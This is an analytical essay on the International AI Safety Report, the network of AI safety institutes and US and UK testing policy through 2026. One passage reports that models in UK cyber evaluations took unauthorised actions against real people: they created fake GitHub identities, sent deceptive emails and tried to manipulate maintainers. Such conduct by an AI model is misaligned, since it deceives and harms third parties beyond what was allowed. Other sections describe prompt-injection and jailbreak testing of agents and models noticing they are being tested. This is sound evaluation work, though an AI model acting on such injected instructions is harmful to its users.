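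For now, the Report depends heavily on the British government and on Bengio as chair. The 2025 edition names ten secretariat staff and the 2026 edition fourteen, nine of them at the British institute. The government's published promise includes no sum of money or end date, and its commitment to Bengio as chair covered only 2025, although he stayed on for the next edition. Gray found that living organisations tended to have secretariats with real authority. The Report's secretariat has an administrative role, and most of its staff work for a national agency that could give them other tasks.

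Little information is available about the report after February 2026. The Australian Government's *First key update* (2025), a page that officials revised on 1 June 2026, still mentions only the two updates from 2025. It is unclear whether another update followed in the second half of 2026, or whether Britain has committed money to a third edition. If the third edition follows the timing of the first two, it would be due in early 2027.

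A long gap between updates would damage the International AI Safety Report more than it would a report on a slower-moving subject. The newest evidence in the 2026 edition is about a year old, and its writers had already argued that a yearly report was too slow. Without updates, the Report would undergo what Mahoney and Thelen call drift, in which an institution stays the same but its effect changes because its surroundings have changed.

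### Doubts about balance

Some researchers reject the worries behind the Report altogether. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity as nonsense. Bengio replies that people argued mostly from opinion and theory when Britain commissioned the Report in late 2023, but that its writers now have much more evidence and largely agree on the core findings.

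The chair, who is well known for his warnings about AI, picks the writers and settles the wording. The writers' agreement would be more convincing if someone else had chosen them, and a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the conclusions result from his choice of writers.

The contributor lists are evidence against part of that suspicion. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, prominent critics of predictions of AI catastrophe, and the reviewers include companies with a commercial interest in playing down the risks. The text also records disagreement. On loss of control in the next several years, Bengio reported in 2025 that some experts found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but it leaves ministers to choose among the three views.

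The narrower scope, which leaves out sections on bias and privacy, also makes the Report more open to the charge of neglecting present-day problems, which Tech Policy Press had made against the early summits. The Report says that the United Nations panel and others cover those subjects. Another possible defence is that several of its "emerging" risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, are already causing harm.

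### Who has used it

In most documented uses outside legislation, governments shared the Report with others. The British government published the 2025 executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official languages of the United Nations other than English. Its technology department, DSIT, presented that edition in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons select committee. Australia's industry department has pages on the second edition and both key updates, where it names the Australian panel member and the local groups that contributed. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* also summarises the findings.

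These examples show that officials in several capitals have the Report, as the channel view requires, but not that anyone made a decision because of it. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, so some circulation is expected.

In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, approved of model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises a specific safeguard if its model has a specific dangerous ability. He also tied safety to fair access to computing power and data. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in his foreword that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and enable adoption, and neither minister promised any rules. Both treated the Report as compatible with the pro-adoption agenda that began in Paris, which may help explain why governments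 have been content to keep it.

The nearest thing to a concrete demand came from Germany. Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and worked on the Report as a member of its panel, called for a German safety institute that would follow the risks and "continuously" advise the federal government. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, he said that Germany should now build into its institutions what the Report was already indicating, and that other major AI nations were a step ahead. He was using the Report to press his own government for a new testing body, but he was speaking as an adviser and might well have wanted such an institute without the Report.

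## Did the network of AI safety institutes continue?

The Network still has all ten founding members, including the United States, and published its first joint guidance in July 2026. But it has not announced a joint test since July 2025. It also dropped the word "safety" from its name and now describes its purpose as measuring AI rather than reducing harm.

### What the founders promised

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to link their testing bodies. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) lists steps they "may" take, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. The signatories also intended to use the Report to guide their policies "where appropriate".

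The testing bodies adopted a mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members are from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join as separate members. Kenya joined without having signed. China and India are not members, although both later signed the Paris statement.

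In the mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common best practices for testing, including joint tests
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- help for countries at all levels of development to take part

The statement qualifies almost every promise with "we plan" or "as appropriate". Like the summit declarations, it is not binding, and it gives the Network no power to demand a model from a company, delay a release or overrule a member. Some members lack such powers at home too. The British institute, for example, cannot legally compel companies to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

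The United States was the network's first chair. The fact sheet on the launch (2024) from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and fraudulent impersonations. The total combined separate pledges by governments and charities rather than a common budget. The members also agreed on six qualities that risk assessments should have, including reproducibility, and hoped to bring shared principles on synthetic content to the Paris summit.

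There were doubts about the Network from the beginning. A week after the launch, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported concerns about the future of the American institute and signs that Britain was backing away from making developers submit models for testing.

### Three rounds of joint testing

The members ran three joint exercises in nine months, mainly to learn how to test together. They treated the scores as secondary.

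| | Pilot, November 2024 | Paris summit, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | All members except the United States | All members except the United States |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Six anonymous models, two of them as judges |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks, plus 119 hacking exercises |
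| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Main result | Scores on one test differed by more than 5 points until the teams compared code | Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English | The two agents handled 46% and 23% of fraud and leak tasks safely, on average |

The pilot is the simplest example of why results from different countries are hard to compare. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, on the same school mathematics problems, known as GSM8K. Each team put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Software extracted the final answer from each response and marked it correct only if it exactly matched the answer key.

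In tests of the same model, Singapore first recorded a score of 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams shared their code and logs, read through the model's responses together and found two causes. Their programs extracted answers from the text differently, and the teams had set different limits on how much the model could write. Either difference can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, for example if the model reaches its limit just before stating the answer. Once the teams had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

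Even then, a small gap remained. The American result was 96.4% ± 0.5 and the British one 94.8% ± 0.6, so the ranges do not overlap. The difference hardly matters for school mathematics, but if a law applied only to models above a certain score, the same model could be covered in one country but not in another.

The second test in the pilot produced a larger gap that debugging could not fix. It used SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short passages, including some questions that the passages do not answer, to see whether the model would make things up. The teams scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that was right, and recall (R), the share of the right answer that the model gave. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so a high score requires both high precision and high recall. Britain got 73.3%, Singapore 77.5% and the United States 82.7%.

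The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer improving its prompts, while the other two had used basic prompts. All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The highest score probably matters most to someone looking for dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker will also work on the prompt. The teams found the spread of scores across methods more informative than any single score.

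American testers ran the third test alone, with general knowledge questions in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have made the gap look bigger.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which came out during the Paris summit. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers judged whether the models' responses were safe and relevant. Singapore also co-led the Network's work on testing, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI).

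*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Surprisingly, English did worse on privacy than several other languages.

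The testers also asked another AI model to mark the responses, since human marking is slow. In six of the ten languages it disagreed with the human markers more than 5% of the time, and in Japanese 18.9% of the time. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the tested model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI marker accepted this response, but the human marker did not.

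A test that works in one legal system may measure nothing in another, even if it is translated well. One prompt about intellectual property involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canadian testers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped a Canadian user copy it would be doing nothing wrong.

### Testing agents

The Network published the third exercise alongside a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were requests for an agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file the agent had to open contained hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger.

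In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The two AI judges were less reliable than in the earlier exercise, disagreeing with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases.

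The Canadian team's tests in Farsi show that a good safety score can be misleading. One agent scored about eight points safer in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The testers concluded that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

Britain led the other part, in which British, Australian and EU testers gave two models hacking exercises from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. The choice of collection affected the success rate more than any setting the testers changed. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and write, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), barely improved the results. Technical faults may have lowered the scores, since they occurred in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt"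 instead of "encrypt.py", which was enough to ruin four out of ten attempts.

The report on the exercise also contains a mistake. In its detailed analysis, raising the temperature, a setting that makes responses more random, hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's. The report's key findings reverse the two models, and so does UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

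The United States is not listed among the participants in the second and third exercises, though the hacking tests used American code for Cybench. Neither report explains its absence. British testers called the agent exercise the largest that members had run. Some members have since tested together in smaller groups. In one test, Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart gave agents 12 realistic office and customer service tasks, and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data.

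### A name without "safety"

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name was meant to reflect the group's evolving priorities and to help the science of measurement keep pace with AI.

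The press release never mentions risk or harm, and "safety" appears only in the old name. The specialist news service MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* reported the change alongside the British institute's own switch from "Safety" to "Security" that February. The American institute had also become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so the network's old name no longer described these two members, which had led the first pilot with Singapore. Australia's industry department later used the new name on its page about the 2025 agent tests, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

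No new mission statement accompanied the new name. The nearest equivalents are the press release and the descriptions that members published in 2026.

| Subject | Mission statement, November 2024 | Texts from December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance AI safety, explain risks to governments and suggest ways to minimise harm | Build shared ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do |
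| Research | Study risks and capabilities, and share relevant results | Strengthen the science of evaluation |
| Testing | Develop best practices, run joint tests and share results of national evaluations | Develop best practices |
| Guidance | Find shared approaches to interpreting tests | Advise outside evaluators on running tests |
| Inclusion | Help countries at all levels of development take part | Take languages and cultures into account when testing |
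| Expected benefit | Less harm, and AI's benefits shared among countries | Public trust, wider adoption and new jobs |

The biggest omission is mitigation, or what to do about a risk once it is found. The later texts also leave out the offer to share national test results, the pledge to bring in poorer countries, the research on synthetic content and the six qualities of a good risk assessment. Press releases and blog posts are shorter and looser than a mission statement, so a missing clause does not prove that members abandoned the work. But three texts over eight months omit the same things, which is unlikely to be an accident.

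### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which the members agreed. Most were matters of good scientific practice, such as stating the purpose of a test, reporting uncertainty and making the methods repeatable. The post also listed five open questions:

- whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm
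- what to put first when money and time are short
- which details to publish and which to withhold
- how flexible templates for reports should be
- how to test whole AI systems rather than just the models inside them

Risk models are an odd item on this list, because the founders had set out to explain risks to governments. The post's explanation is that some tests, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. This is true, but a government deciding whether to hold back a model would need to know how a score relates to harm.

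Members planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit that month and did meet in Seoul in July, beside another research conference. They released their first guidance at the same time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models and that businesses and governments may rely on when they adopt AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) groups its advice under four headings:

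1. **Objectives.** Evaluators should decide exactly what they want to measure and then choose a test that measures it. They should check whether a test is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to tell them apart.
2. **Comparability.** They should mark every model's responses by the same rules. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the best that each model can do.
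3. **Elicitation.** This means drawing out what a model is capable of, for instance by improving the prompt. Evaluators should do it on one part of the test questions, typically 70–80% of them, and keep the rest unseen for the final score.
4. **Running the test.** They should begin with small trial runs, keep full logs and look for faults. A model might find the answers online, for example, or behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested.

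Much of this advice addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises. A small trial run with full logs could have exposed Singapore's extraction problem early, and the guidance recommends checking AI judges against human ones. The members already knew that the school mathematics test was probably saturated when they used it in the pilot.

The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something they could not easily do otherwise. An evaluator who wanted to know whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon would learn how to run a question-and-answer test properly, but would need other guidance for an uplift study, which matters most for that question.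 The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, although the founders had given this as their example of the guidance they planned to provide.

The members say they may cover these areas in later publications, and UK AISI says agents will get particular attention next. The members had finished their own agent tests a year before the first guidance came out, so the written advice lags behind both the technology and their own experience. Meanwhile, individual institutes have taken up three of the open questions. Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about what to publish, and France's about priorities when resources are short.

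### Did the new focus protect the Network or empty it?

The case that it protected the Network rests mainly on the behaviour of the United States. On 3 February 2026 the Report came out without American endorsement. Ten days later NIST, the American standards agency, published the Network's points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). American officials had hosted the San Diego meeting, and they said that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. The July guidance draws heavily on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the Network, although CAISI did not yet have that name in 2024 and ten bodies had launched the group together. Claiming this credit suggests that the United States was not about to leave the Network.

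A technical forum also suits CAISI's instructions. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI would find it hard to stay in a group that drafted rules for American companies, but it can easily defend comparing test methods. The network may have changed its name to keep the United States in. The timing fits, though no member has said so publicly.

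The same instructions are a good reason to worry about the Network's current purpose. NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests". Britain talks about trust and jobs in its press release. If the United States, which has most of the leading developers, is a member partly to fend off foreign rules, the Network is a poor place to prepare such rules.

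The Network's record before the new name shows little work on catastrophic risks, contrary to what the critics' case assumes. Apart from the hacking tests, the joint exercises mostly covered school mathematics, copyright, crime and fraud. None of the reports describes a test of an unreleased frontier model. The American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024, as Hersey noted at the time, but they did this as a pair, not through the Network. The Network had always worked mostly on measurement, and the new name made that official. It did lose a written commitment that members could have used to argue for doing more, along with the joint tests, which had given ten governments practice in working on the same problem.

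There is at least one sign that people outside the member governments use the Network's work. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, links to the Network's multilingual report. The brief extends multilingual testing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Network's exercise had not tested. A footnote in the Network's guidance cites the requirement in the EU's code of practice that evaluations be valid and reproducible. The guidance could help a company meet that requirement, but the footnote is not evidence that the code drew on the Network.

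Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create a testing institute that will work with foreign partners on common standards, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). This is a clear opportunity for the Network, although Germany was not listed as a member in July.

In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when models cross dangerous thresholds. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but would rather connect many expert bodies through common standards, as the internet's technical organisations do. The Network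 already looks a little like this, but Komaitis wants bodies that can challenge governments and companies. So far the Network's members have agreed only on how to run a test, not on what anyone should do if a model fails it.

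## What became of the American and British institutes?

Both institutes still test frontier models. The British institute stopped working on bias in 2025 but kept working on severe risks, and it still publishes unwelcome findings about leading companies' models. The American institute, CAISI, gained access to more companies' models in May 2026. Within three months it had lost its director, most of its freedom to publish, and the lead role in vetting new models.

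These two bodies matter more to the channel view than the Network's other members because they have tested leading companies' models before release. A government that first sees a model on launch day can only react to it. If it sees the model a few weeks earlier, it can tell the company about a flaw, argue for a delay or, if it has the legal power, order one.

### Britain: from "Safety" to "Security"

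Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name in Munich on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. The government said the institute would focus on how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

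The subjects dropped from the institute's remit had little to do with the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley, so it does better on the mandate test than the loss of the word "safety" from its name suggests. The timing also lends some support to Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris statement, which was partly that the text neglected national security. A name with "security" in it was probably also easier to defend in Washington, and the government may have had both reasons for the change.

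The institute has no statutory power to make companies hand over a model, so its access depends on their consent. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describe the institute's pre-release testing as voluntary, but say the British government has a more institutionalised role in testing than the American government.

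Britain also spends far more on its institute, though it has far fewer leading developers. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

The British institute reported that AI models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute said the actions came from a few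 connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. Its researchers still do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers normally can't switch these off, so the institute evidently still had special access to both companies' models. The episode reflects badly on the institute's precautions, and it is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. But it published the number, named the models and admitted it could not fully explain what had happened. By then, the American institute was under orders to stop publishing its own findings.

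### The American institute up to May 2026

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. The public therefore had no guarantee of seeing results, even under the administration that founded the institute.

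On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its title. Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, because CAISI was supposed to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more positive. In a statement that MacKenzie quotes, he said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

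Events over the following year mostly supported Carson's view. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes how CAISI kept working with the two original companies to protect businesses from AI security risks such as malicious hackers. CAISI also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports CAISI's conclusion that DeepSeek's model fell short on accuracy, security and cost.

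On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, it now had arrangements with five of the leading American developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of models already on the market and of advanced models not yet released.

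Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request doesn't show whether it could have carried it out. Specialists from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified environments. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

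Industry groups welcomed the agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right part of government for this work and that a strong role for it could help collaboration with other countries.

The institute's leadership was unstable. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, was in charge when CAISI announced the May agreements, but he resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 21 July 2026). The head of NIST, its parent agency, is now also CAISI's acting director.

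### Executive Order 14409

By early May, the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models before release. The White House was worried about models good at hacking, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had at first given only to selected organisations so they could look for security flaws. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to require such reviews but could build a voluntary process from the tools of CAISI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

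President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It is voluntary, as Ball and Frazier had advised, but CAISI does not run it. The text, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the work to the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency. They only have to consult the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST. The process has four steps:

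1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
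4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

The 30 days therefore come before the limited release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order also says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so it is not a binding constraint.

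The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. It also says that the draft did not include the Secretary of Commerce among the officials to consult. Someone evidently argued for giving the department a role, but it got only a minor one.

The new process overlaps with CAISI's agreements but differs from them in important ways.

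| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, within the Commerce Department | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Risks | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and other national security risks | Advanced hacking ability |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Companies | Five known developers | Any developer with a covered model |
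| Can companies decline? | Yes | Yes |
| Public information | Some evaluations, until June 2026 | Tests classified, framework unpublished |

The order's test covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI can still examine that danger under its own agreements.

The order is an example of layering because CAISI's agreements stayed in place alongside it. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials complained the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

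### The instruction to stop publishing

That Journal report, from 9 June, said administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

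Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed with the effort to secure American systems, praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that adversaries might steal the technology or tamper with it. But he asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible".

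Senator Budd shared the administration's security goals but thought the pause went too far. In his letter, he argued that open findings help other researchers and companies, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He saw publication as a way to compete with China.

CAISI's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The pause therefore either had exceptions or did not last for every kind of model. Still, ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. An assessment of a Chinese model that anyone can download also provides no information about unreleased American models, for which CAISI's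 access is most valuable.

### A framework that few people have read

A White House official told Semafor that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August, the administration presented the draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unreleased, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October.

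Outsiders therefore know its contents only from press reports. According to Nolan, it covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither "state of the art" nor "national security risks" had a clear definition. Companies should hand over a version as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies will review it. That leaves little time to fix a serious problem unless the company delays the launch.

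The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log access to them in detail. Company employees would also have limited access, which suggests a developer could not freely use its own unreleased model during the review. This might address a known weakness of many AI oversight proposals, which ignore the risks of a company using a powerful model internally before it goes on sale.

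The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that worry US officials most. American developers of open models disagree about whether being left out helps them. They would face fewer obstacles, but customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls it "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street told Nolan that it was becoming a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

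Levi and colleagues found no penalty for staying out, but they warned that a company might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting access to federal cybersecurity resources or being chosen as a trusted partner. Companies had also just seen the government use export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that action affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer might reasonably submit a model to avoid similar treatment. The pressure to do so comes from other powers that the government already had before the order, and from companies' fear of how it might use them.

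### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers measure and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Criminals might also learn which model to use from a report that one is unusually good at finding a certain kind of flaw. And developers may share more when they trust the government to protect their trade secrets.

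These reasons cover the test questions, some results and the companies' confidential information. They do not obviously cover the definition of a covered model, the review procedure or how officials choose trusted partners. Campus Technology points out that without such information, customers, smaller developers and researchers cannot tell whether the government applies its rules consistently. Semafor noted that companies the White House did not brief could also have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

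Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and said secret, voluntary rules could not govern such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, told Nolan that this work belonged in an agency that people could question, not inside the national security apparatus. Administration officials have not explained why the whole document must stay private. Forlini could not establish whether their reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice or something else.

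Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems become a target if they hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats. It also says companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Classification can limit who sees this material, but outsiders cannot check whether the protection works.

### CAISSI and the White House

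The centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST last changed its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order.

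CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change was almost certainly a response to the order, which required agencies to drop the abbreviation "AI", although neither the White House nor NIST has said so directly. Other agencies were slower to comply, and some still used "AI" on 6 December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Lutnick's renaming in 2025 had announced a change of emphasis, whereas the 2026 name seems to reflect only the president's preferred vocabulary.

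The change in who supervises the centre matters more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

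Both could happen. A centre with $10 million, an acting director and only voluntary agreements would benefit from a powerful patron. Anyone can see whether its budget grows, but a finding that officials soften before publication, or never publish, leaves no public trace. The informal arrangement makes this worse because Congress has no written rule to examine.

The White House also has a new AI body. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported its creation on 4 October, days after the president met the heads of the largest AI companies. In September, Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor the pact, according to ABC News, and has not publicly given CAISSI the job of monitoring it.

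### How much of the American capacity remains

CAISI still has the agreements and the experience of more than 40 evaluations. According to its web page, its tasks are still to test American and foreign systems and to study demonstrable risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It has probably lost some expertise, since ABC News reports departures as well as the changes in leadership, but the government has not closed the centre or withdrawn it from testing. OpenAI, a major developer, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

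The events of 2026 are an early test of the channel view's main claim, that governments act faster or more strongly because these institutions exist. Concern about Mythos created the political will to examine models before release. CAISI already had agreements, staff and two years of practice, yet the administration gave the lead to the NSA and the other two agencies. On its face, that decision supports the critics.

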